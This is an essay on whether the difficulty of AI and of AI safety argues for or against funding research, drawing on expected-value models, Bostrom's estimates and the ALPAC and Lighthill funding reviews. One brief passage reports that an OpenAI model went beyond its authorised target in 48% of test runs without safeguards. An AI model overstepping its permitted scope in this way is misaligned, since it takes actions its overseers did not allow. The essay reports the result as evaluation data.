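# Does the difficulty of AI discourage research or motivate it?

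## What is said to be hard, and how difficulty bears on the value of research

The founders of artificial intelligence (AI) met at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoping for quick progress, but for decades the work kept proving harder than enthusiasts had expected. A funding agency that thinks a problem is out of reach will spend its money elsewhere, and a student who thinks so will pick another subject. Critics have therefore accused people who dwell on the difficulty of AI, or of making it safe, of driving researchers and funds away from problems whose solution could bring very large benefits. The usual reply is that difficulty is a reason to propose solutions and to fund research, above all on safety.

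Each side relies, mostly without stating it, on a view of how difficulty affects the value of research. Simple arithmetic can make that view explicit once we specify which difficulty we mean.

### Two difficulties, five conclusions

Two tasks are said to be hard: building AI and making it safe. Building AI means making machines that match or exceed human abilities. The most ambitious goals are artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, and superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Making AI safe means ensuring that such machines do what is good for people. In the 2000s, this problem was called Friendly AI, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI whose design makes its goals reliably good for humanity. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, the problem of making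 AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend.

An answer to one question leaves the other open. A person can hold that AGI is fifty years off and will be simple to control, or that AGI is close and nobody has any idea how to control it, and the two beliefs call for very different spending. In public argument people draw at least five conclusions:

- AI is hard, so drop it.
- AI is hard, so work on its safety is premature.
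- Safety is hard, so do more work on it.
- Safety is hard, so stop building AI.
- Safety is hard, so give up.

None of these conclusions follows from its premise alone. Theiew that AI research should be dropped because AI is hard also assumes that the same money would achieve more elsewhere. The charge of prematurity assumes that safety research can wait without loss. *Why We Need Friendly AI* makes a typical call for more safety work, arguing that giving an AI human values is challenging but may be possible, and that success would avert a catastrophe and do enormous good. Yudkowsky had made a similar case in a 2008 book chapter. Both arguments still need to show that more work makes success more likely. People who want to stop building AI also have to argue that a halt is feasible and would do more good than harm. Giving up makes sense only if nothing anyone does can change the outcome.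 In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) granted that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined, but they did not believe that it was.

They wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that began in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, later turned to its risks and to Friendly AI, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Their paper also addresses the complaint that safety work is premature. They conceded that nobody knew how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, so nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades. But they argued that the failure of the Dartmouth forecasts did not prove that AI would never succeed, and that researchers in 2010 had better algorithms, faster hardware, bigger budgets and far larger datasets than their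 predecessors. With so much at stake and the date so uncertain, they thought it best to plan for the possibility of AI in the medium term, a modest claim that has held up well.

Mathematics gives one example of how far the difficulty of building AI has receded. The research organisation Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a collection of original problems, with more than sixty mathematicians because AI systems were getting too good at the older tests. henry (2026) traced the scores in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. When Epoch added its hardest level, Tier 4, on 11 July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the 50 problems. Most of the people who wrote them were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent some weeks researching each problem, and Epoch warned on its page of samples that AI might not solve some of them for decades.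 By September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem in the set that no AI system had solved before.

The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the organisation corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed 7, which left 43. Counting all seven removed problems as failures would still leave Astra above 80%. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so the scores of its own models call for some caution. henry adds that Astra solved only 2 of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which Epoch requires a complete proof that a computer can check. Despite these caveats, the warning about decades held for only fourteen months.

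A high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 83.0% on the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permitted scope. On that test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards. OpenAI, which built the test, reports 0% for Astra.

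### What success would be worth

The complaint that talk of difficulty scares off researchers matters only if success would be very valuable. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the classic statement that it would be. It begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* still introduces the idea with his words.

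Many people who quote the passage leave out Good's proviso that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. An article on Gizmodo includes it. So even in 1965, the benefit from solving the problem of building the machine depended on solving the problem of controlling it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, which counts against his judgment of how hard the machine would be to build but has little bearing on his estimate of its value.

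Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute described the benefits more concretely, writing that an AI smarter than people could help to eradicate diseases, avert long-term nuclear risks and let people live richer and more meaningful lives. They were answering Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, who had suggested in 2000 that governments restrict such technologies worldwide. They argued against restriction because it would mean giving up such large benefits, and because the size of those benefits would make any treaty hard to enforce.

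In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could draw 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then sustain about 10^38 human lives at a time, so each century of delay in settling it loses about 10^38 potential lives, or some 10^29 every second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

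Bostrom concluded that for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, matters far more than speed. Taken alone, the cost of delay seems an overwhelming argument for haste, and against anybody who slows AI down by calling it hard. But galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now might shift the date of settlement by years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, one percentage point of extra probability that it happens at all is worth ten million years of it. (Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".) *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for the effective altruism movement, notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss through extinction and forget the cost of delay.

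The conclusion holds only if welfare adds up across people, at least roughly, and a life far in the future counts about as much as one now. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which the duty is mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. Speed then matters again, because people alive today will die of old age if the technology arrives late, and someone who holds this view has to weigh that risk against the risk of catastrophe. Much of the disagreement between those who want AI soon and those who want it safe is about whose lives count.

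If Bostrom is right, the harm done by discouraging AI research depends on the kind of research. Discouraging capability research, which makes AI systems more able, delays progress. But the world may lose its whole future if people are talked out of safety research that would have made a difference.

### What one more unit of work buys

The value of extra work on a problem depends on how much it changes the chance of a solution. If solving the problem is worth B, and the chance that someone solves it is P₀ without the extra work and P₁ with it, then the extra work is worth B × (P₁ − P₀). The table uses invented numbers. In every row, success is worth 1,000,000 and the extra work takes the same effort.

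| Problem | Chance without the work | Chance with the work | Change (percentage points) | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95.5% | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Hard | 10% | 12% | 2 | 20,000 |
| Nearly impossible | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 | 1 |

Extra work is most valuable on the hard problem, even though it still leaves an 88% chance that nobody solves it. It is worth less on the easy problem because somebody was going to solve that anyway. On the nearly impossible problem, it doubles the chance of success but is worth almost nothing. Other numbers would give a different order, and an easy problem that nobody was working on would rank above all three. Difficulty alone is therefore not a good reason to leave a problem or to fund it, because it doesn't show how much the extra work would raise the chance of a solution.

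People who advise donors usually break the same quantity into three factors. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines them. Importance is the good that comes from solving a given percentage of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more unit represents. For example, a thousand dollars is a 10% increase for a field that has received ten thousand, but a 0.00001% increase for one that has received ten billion. Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra unit of resources, or the marginal return.

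Neglectedness was already the main argument for Friendly AI in 2011, when the mathematician John Baez was deciding how to spend his time. A reader reminded him of Yudkowsky's view that millions of bright people already worked for the environment, so one more would matter less there than in a less crowded field. Baez stayed with his environmental Azimuth Project. *What To Do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his defence that the project might "fall flat on its face" but was at least trying something new. This is also an argument from neglectedness, because an approach can be neglected even within a crowded field.

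### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The table took the probabilities as given, but nobody has them for a research question that people need to answer only once. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote two essays on how to set priorities when people don't know how difficult a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. His examples included fusion power and both difficulties of AI, namely producing a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values.

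He starts with a simplification. Every problem has a threshold D, measured in units of effort: anything short of D achieves nothing, and D solves the problem completely. What people are uncertain about is where D lies. As a rough test of real ignorance, Cotton-Barratt proposes that no range from X to 10X should hold more than about 30% of the probability. The handiest distribution that passes the test is log-uniform, which means that D is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 1,000 and 2,000. If x is the least effort that might suffice and y the most, the chance of success by the time people have spent z units is

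P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x = 1 and y = 10^6, each doubling of effort adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, that of a million is 13.8, and 0.69/13.8 is about 0.05. Going from 1 unit of effort to 2 adds as much as going from 250,000 to 500,000. The chance that the next unit brings success is the slope of the curve, 1/(13.8 × z), which is inversely proportional to the effort already made, z.

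Failure gives some information about difficulty. If z units have gone by without success, the part of the range below z is ruled out and the probabilities for the rest scale up to total 1. The chance of success in the next unit is then 1/(z × ln(y/z)).

| Effort spent so far | Chance of success by then | Chance for the next unit, as estimated at the start | The same, after failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
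| 10 | 17% | 0.72% | 0.87% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.0072% | 0.014% |
| 100,000 | 83% | 0.000072% | 0.00043% |

Even in the last column, a unit of work at the 10-unit stage is worth about two thousand times as much as one at the 100,000-unit stage. If the effort so far stays at 10 units and the worst-case difficulty rises a millionfold, from 10^6 to 10^12, the next unit's chance of success falls only from 0.87% to 0.39%, because difficulty affects the chance only through its logarithm. For anyone deciding whether to fund a daunting problem, the model's most useful result is that the amount of work already done matters far more than how hard the problem might turn out to be.

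The example also shows the danger of relying on a single best guess. The average difficulty is about 72,000 units. A funder who treated that average as the actual difficulty would conclude that the first 1,000 units are sure to achieve nothing, even though, under the full distribution, they have an even chance of solving the problem.

The sequel, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, moves from estimating chances to estimating value. It gives the benefit of an extra unit as k × B/z, where B is now the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and k depends on the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt points out that these terms match the donors' three factors: B is importance, 1/z is neglectedness and k is tractability. He had not set out to derive those factors, and he takes the match as some evidence that the donors' scheme is robust.

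His worked example is fusion, for which he assumes annual research spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total resources reach a hundred times the present amount. Because other people keep funding the field, he divides by annual spending instead of the total to date. This gives 0.5 × 1,000/(5 × 4.6), where 4.6 is the logarithm of 100, or about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He presents the inputs as rough guesses, but someone who thought fusion ten times less likely to work would still expect about $2 of benefit per extra dollar, which is not a reason to drop it.

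### Where the arithmetic fails

The logarithmic model favours research only on problems that might be easy, and Cotton-Barratt notes two exceptions. A perpetual motion machine is almost certainly impossible, so it is a bad investment however neglected it is. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but nobody is yet within the range of effort where success is plausible, so the model is no use for estimating the value of the next dollar. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether it belongs with these exceptions. The claim that AI is very hard gives only a weak reason to leave the field if it means "perhaps a thousand times harder than you think", but a strong one if it means "impossible by any method now in sight" and is true.

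A known minimum effort causes a similar problem. Cotton-Barratt considers a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will definitely take 1,000 units of effort. The first 10 units have no chance of finishing the task, so a small funder who expects no successors should not fund it. If others will continue the work, early effort still has value because it helps them finish sooner. The opposite case is a problem that a slow, dull method is certain to solve with 100,000 units of effort. Searching for a shortcut then has roughly the usual returns at first, and the probability of finishing is concentrated near 100,000 units.

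The simple version of the model assumes that an extra dollar from one funder has no effect on what the others spend. Cotton-Barratt admits that this could be wrong in either direction, since work in a field may draw other people in by showing that it is worthwhile, or drive them away by taking the best opportunities. What people say about a field must also be able to attract or discourage others. A respected scientist who calls a problem hopeless can discourage far more work than she could ever do herself, and the calculation for a single project leaves this out. Only actual cases can show how large the effect is.

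Work can also do harm, in which case P₁ is lower than P₀ and more effort makes matters worse. If reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, as Bostrom estimates, then a project that brought superintelligence ten years nearer would do net harm if it raised the risk of existential catastrophe by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Few people would trust anyone's estimate of a risk to that precision, so it can be unclear whether a project helps or harms even when the stakes are clearly high. Safety research can also do harm, since a technique that makes a system easier to control may also make it more useful and speed up its spread.

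A large enough prize can outweigh a tiny probability of success. In the first table the nearly impossible problem came last because all three prizes were equal. If its prize were a hundred thousand times larger, it would come first. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, takes an example from a later article by Bostrom, which supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy lives. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a percentage point is then worth 10^39 lives on average, far more than any hospital or vaccine could save. The paper calls this result "Pascalian fanaticism", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness should outweigh every earthly consideration. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines the fault, for choices between ethical theories, as too much sensitivity to the stakes and too little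 to the credence (how likely the theory is to be true). The definition carries over easily to research projects, where a grant-maker with this fault would fund the project with the largest claimed benefit and give little regard to its chance of success.

Strict expected value does lead there, but rationality doesn't require anyone to apply it to lives saved. *Exceeding Expectations* explains that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice allow any degree of caution about lives. An agent can satisfy all of them and still prefer saving a few people for certain to a gamble that would save more on average. Ignoring every chance below some cut-off is a cruder remedy. A thousand researchers might each shift the odds by less than the cut-off but together shift them by much more, and this rule would give each of them a reason not to take part.

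The LessWrong user XiXiDu applied the objection to AI safety in 2011 in *What To Do*, asking at what point one should disregard tiny probabilities of vast benefits and wait for empirical evidence. He thought the arguments for Friendly AI were very strong but was uneasy about how much they seemed to require of him. One commenter replied that the probability was not tiny. If civilisation lasted long enough to build such machines, he could not see how anyone would rationally put the chance that they wipe out humanity below 12%. His figure was a guess based on other guesses, and it only partly answers the objection. The formula uses the change that research makes to the risk, which can be tiny even when the risk is large.

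The case can be made without astronomical numbers. Bostrom supposed that a sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. On that basis, a programme that cut the risk by one percentage point would save 2.4 billion years of life in expectation, without counting future generations. This is a large but ordinary benefit, comparable with what people hope for from the fight against major diseases, and Bostrom accepted that on such terms existential risk would be one very important cause among several. The charge of fanaticism does not apply to this version of the case, though it does apply to anyone who thinks research could reduce the risk by only a trillionth and relies on the vast number of possible future lives to justify it.

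### When difficulty changes the choice of project

Great difficulty can affect which problem is best to work on, as well as whether a given problem is worth working on. Suppose that a complete solution to AI safety is worth 100 and a partial one 20. If a year's work raises the chance of the complete solution by 1 percentage point and that of the partial one by 2, the complete solution is the better target, with an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.4. If the complete solution turns out to be ten times harder to advance, its expected gain falls to 0.1. The partial solution is then the better target, but the case for working on safety remains.

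The Singularity Institute itself listed alternatives of this sort. Besides the theory of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky and colleagues named models of AI risk, better institutions for handling that risk, and the emulation of human brains, in which a computer would reproduce the brain of a particular person with known motivations. Someone who came to think the theory was hopelessly hard could work on any of these without concluding that safety was unachievable.

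Replacing a hard project with a lesser one makes sense only if the lesser one would do good if it succeeded. One can argue that an AI modelled loosely on the human brain, with some precautions built in, is worth pursuing in case a fully Friendly AI proves too hard, since a machine with roughly human values would be better than one with arbitrary values. The objection is that roughly human values are not close enough, and that such a machine, if it worked, would itself cause the catastrophe. If so, success would do harm, however hard the better project is.

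## Two government reviews that cut funding: machine translation in 1966 and British AI in 1973

In the 1950s, American government agencies began funding computer programs to translate Russian science into English. Many of the researchers they funded wanted to match the quality of human translation with no human involved. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that this goal was out of reach for the foreseeable future. He wanted researchers to build partly automated systems on principles they already understood, and he thought pursuing the goal was doing harm because they and their sponsors were waiting for full automation instead.

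### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a four-sentence story about a small boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where children play. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer pick the right meaning, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

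The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field, expected context to settle such cases. He thought the meaning of an ambiguous word would be clear if a machine could examine enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand what they read. The story doesn't include any sizes, but readers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. A program with a rule that "pen" near "inkstand" means the writing tool would interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

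Colleagues who heard the argument asked why not simply give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense, because they can infer them. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on, without having stored any of this. He granted that a machine might make such inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

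Bar-Hillel also thought that partial success was misleading people about how much work remained. A twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English versions from word choice alone. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts the number to 3⁴ = 81. That looks like nearly the whole job, but somebody still has to pick the right version. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and a few per cent to be impossible however much effort was made. If he was right, full automation required a large minimum effort, which is one of the exceptions to Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model.

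He concluded that a human "post-editor" should correct the machine's output. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey to which the pen argument is an appendix, described commercial translation of this kind as attainable in the near future. He later became more pessimistic about full automation, and thought it quite certain that machines working alone would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). As early as the beginning of the 1950s, people in the field were complaining that the remoteness of full automation had discouraged thinkers who might have done valuable work on something more modest.

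### What the ALPAC committee compared

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency sponsored machine translation research, and by 1964 its slow progress worried them. In April of that year, the president of the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the NSF's director, according to the opening letter of ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

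Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the report thirty years later, shows that the committee settled a lot before it looked at any translations. It accepted two possible grounds for public support. Research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could be expected to bring early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee allowed only the second ground for machine translation. It therefore asked whether the agencies needed more or cheaper translation from Russian, and found that they did not. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Scientists who needed a lot of Russian could learn to read it in 200 hours or less.

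The comparison of the two methods then went badly for the machines.

| | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 days for 50 pages from the fastest service; at least 65 days from the Air Force's outside contractors | 109 days at the Air Force, including post-editing |
| Cost | $9 to $66 per 1,000 words | Unedited output dearer overall once more than 20 people read a document |
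| Quality | The standard of comparison | Mostly decipherable, sometimes misleading or wrong, and about twice as slow to read |

The figure of 20 readers comes from counting readers' time as a cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human translation costs $40 more than raw machine output and that each reader of the raw output loses $2 worth of time. With 20 readers, the lost time cancels out the saving, and with more readers, human translation is cheaper. Most of the 109 days were spent on post-editing and production, so a faster computer would hardly have helped.

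ALPAC's evidence on post-editing was mixed. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. Hutchins objects that the committee stressed the negative answers. He also thinks it unfair that the committee compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration designed for a small set of sentences.

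ALPAC defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human editing. It concluded that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text and that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of it. Bar-Hillel would have agreed, but he responded to the difficulty by recommending systems that worked with a human post-editor. The committee counted it as a failure that the two working systems it discussed both needed one, and it recommended spending the money on people instead.

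Its nine formal recommendations were mostly practical: better ways of evaluating translations, fewer delays, and reference works and machine aids for human translators. None called for basic research, but in a statement to the academy's president, Pierce called for the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics, the study of language by means of computers, on a reasonably large scale. He argued that small experiments and miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive", and that the real problems appear only with big grammars, big dictionaries and a lot of text. The report itself listed six uses for a better science of language, including machine aids to translation, and stated that the necessary research would have to use computers. Few people remember this part. In *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a post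 on the blog Earning My Turns, a blogger who had gone back to the report for a survey of the field admits to having forgotten it too.

### What happened to the money

ALPAC put the government's spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins found that this included $1.4 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that few people regarded as machine translation, $59,000 for ALPAC itself, and military grants that were probably spent largely on computer equipment. He estimated that spending on American machine translation research itself was closer to $12–13 million.

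Some of the decline came before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. Nelson (1967), reporting in the journal *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation and expected the report to give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The field went without substantial government funding for about twenty years. It might have shrunk slowly even if the committee had reached different conclusions, but ALPAC's reputation kept it small, and Hutchins recalls that interest in machine translation became almost shameful.

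The money for linguistics is harder to trace. Hutchins follows the surviving translation projects to their end dates but mentions no linguistics programme on the scale Pierce had asked for. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) did fund some work on computing with language through the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Terry Winograd wrote a program that could converse in English about toy blocks. But ARPA was supporting AI there before ALPAC reported, so this was hardly a response to Pierce. On this evidence, the agencies acted promptly on the advice that saved them money but did little about the advice to fund linguistics.

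Bar-Hillel and ALPAC were largely right about the methods of the day. Programs built from dictionaries and grammar rules could not choose between meanings as a reader does, and Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, still found that computers "cannot predict meaning". The committee was less reliable on what would be useful. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins from English into French. The bulletins used such restricted language that the box-in-the-pen problem rarely came up. Canada needed these translations every day, whereas the committee had considered only American agencies' need for translations from Russian. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates a general revival of the field, with new approaches, to the 1980s.

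Saying "never" about the goal was a mistake. Current language models can tell the two meanings of "pen" apart, and on much scientific prose they come close to a competent translator, though careful publishers still employ a post-editor. Bar-Hillel had ruled out a universal encyclopedia because he assumed people would have to supply it, but the models learned something like one from huge quantities of text. His more cautious phrase, "the foreseeable future", holds up better, since the solution needed computers and digital archives that no budget could have bought in 1966. The funding cut probably did little to delay that solution, but it probably deprived the United States of some years of modest, useful systems.

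### Lighthill's survey of AI

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of university research in Britain. In 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid dynamics, for an independent view of AI. Grant applications were increasing, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted the council to buy them an expensive American computer. Lighthill had never worked in AI. He spent two months reading and asking questions, and finished his survey in July 1972. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) contains the survey and comments by four other scientists.

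He sorted the field into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which meant building machines to replace people at particular jobs such as reading print, assembling products or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, which he also called building robots, covered devices and programs that imitate human abilities such as conversation or hand-eye coordination without doing a useful job. He thought A and C each had a clear purpose and some respectable results, though fewer than their practitioners had hoped for. He thought B was worth funding only if it supplied ideas to the other two, and he did not believe that it did.

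Lighthill's list of past disappointments included machine translation, for which he cited ALPAC's review and said that nothing since had weakened its conclusions. He singled out one general cause of the failures, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine a problem's elements grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

In chess, for example, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. A program that searches every possibility d steps ahead, with b choices at each step (the branching factor), has to evaluate b^d final positions. The table assumes a computer that evaluates a million positions a second, far faster than any machine of 1972.

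| Single moves ahead, counting both players | Final positions (35^d) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2,800 trillion | 87 years |

On a machine a thousand times faster, a chess program could look slightly less than two single moves further ahead in the same time. Lighthill therefore thought that better hardware would not rescue the field. The branching is much worse outside chess, because a program that reasons about the everyday world must consider far more than 35 facts or actions at each step.

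Researchers dealt with the explosion using heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which branches to ignore. If a chess program considers only the five most promising moves at each step, then looking ten moves ahead means examining 5^10, or about ten million, positions, which takes ten seconds. Lighthill objected that people had to supply the rules from their own experience, so the intelligence was theirs, and that each set of rules worked in only one domain. He noted that the best chess programs played like good amateurs at a county club. He admired Winograd's program, but it needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about blocks on a table-top, and he expected the explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much wider subject. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever", and he reported a common view that nobody would, before the end of the century, build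 one that learned over a large body of knowledge.

### The replies

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He thought Lighthill's three categories left out AI's actual subject, the structure of problems and information, which can be studied whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether theрlayer uses neurons or transistors. McCarthy also wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic in the ordinary sense was a device for reducing it.

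This was more than professional pride. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, listed the field's general results in his comments on Lighthill, including a method called alpha-beta pruning. The program stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than another it has already checked. It reaches the same decision as a full search, and if it examines the moves in the best order, the number of final positions falls from 35^10 to about 2 × 35^5, or 105 million. The machine in the table would search these in under two minutes, compared with 87 years for the full search. The method doesn't rely on human opinion about any particular position, though a good ordering helps it enormously. But the number still grows exponentially, at half the rate, so pruning only postpones the difficulty. McCarthy conceded that chess at master level would need new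 ideas. He had bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978, and he lost.

Michie also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. He objected to calling the central work "building robots" because the robots were laboratory equipment for testing theories, like wind tunnels in aerodynamics. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued similarly that B should stand for basic research, on which the other two categories depended. But he thought that much British work in this category was about seven years behind the Americans, and that Britain had too few good people to spend a million pounds on it at once. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill.

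McCarthy thought that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he also criticized the field. In his view, too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and too many inventors of general schemes had published predictions that failed. Even the defenders of AI thus accepted much of Lighthill's description, but they disputed whether slow progress on a hard problem was a reason to stop funding it.

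### How much the report caused

By the usual account, the British government ended support for AI at most universities on the basis of Lighthill's report. An overview that now accompanies the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade, but adds that research continued. Edinburgh reorganised its AI work and sidelined Michie, but remained productive. In 1977 David Warren released a fast compiler there for the logic-programming language Prolog. He had written it for the DEC System 10, the American machine Michie had asked for.

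The historian Jon Agar studied the papers of the people involved, and his account weakens the story that an outsider's findings turned the funders against AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on his supposedly independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" and mentions the council's worries about cost. Agar also traces the attack on category B to Lighthill's career-long conviction that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. That conviction would have given him little regard for a category defined by having no practical use, however easy or hard the work was. Other departments at Edinburgh, which had heavy teaching duties, already resented the AI group for its publicity and its freedom to do research.

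British AI would probably have faced tighter funding even without Lighthill's report. ARPA also cut some of its AI spending in the mid-1970s, although the United States had no such report. Lighthill's report gave funders a scientific justification backed by a famous name, which made it easier to defend refusing money and probably made the loss of confidence wider and longer. It is impossible to measure how much of what happened to British AI in that decade was due to him. He took credit for the reorganisation, and told the council's chairman in 1982 that it had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

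Funding returned when the government began to fear competition from Japan, which had announced a national project to build "fifth-generation" computers. In 1983 Britain replied with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years, with about £200 million to come from the state and the rest from industry. The programme included AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had also reviewed British AI for the council, and Agar records that they recommended a significant upgrading of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. The combinatorial explosion was still unsolved, but the new systems got round it by using large amounts of expert knowledge about one narrow domain. Lighthill had said that successful programs did this, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

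The boom alarmed researchers who remembered the 1970s. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel on "the dark ages of AI" discussed what would happen if the promises failed again. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which companies collapsed, governments withdrew, and everyone renamed their projects because nobody could get money for anything called AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter". The market for specialised AI computers did collapse a few years later, and historians have since applied the phrase to the 1970s as well.

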